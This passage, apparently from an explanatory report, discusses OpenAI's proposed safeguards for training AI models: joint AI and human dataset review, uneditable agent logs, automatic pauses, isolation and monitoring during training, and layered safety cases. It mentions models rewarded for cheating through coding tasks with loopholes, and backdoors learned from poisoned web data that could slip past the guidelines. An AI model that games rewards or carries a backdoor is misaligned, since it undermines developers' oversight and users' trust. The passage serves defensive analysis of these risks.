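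OpenAI's proposed guidelines include some useful measures against bad data. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they suggest having both AI agents and people review training datasets, keeping uneditable records of the agents' activity, and automatically pausing a run after a serious alert. The dataset review is meant to avoid rewarding models for cheating, so it deals more directly with accidental contamination, like the coding tasks with loopholes at Anthropic, than with data that an attacker has designed to look harmless.

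By November, OpenAI had begun to require safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection whose importance changes over a model's life. During training, when the company is less sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and keeps frontier models off the live internet. After release, it relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. It says it assesses at each stage whether the protections together are enough. For poisoned data, that assessment would need evidence about attacks that get past several layers, which measuring each layer's success rate separately can't provide.

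Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, doubted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the September proposal would be enough, but thought that fully implementing it would greatly improve on current practice. Its guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, so a developer could follow them closely while training a model that had already learned a backdoor from poisoned web data.
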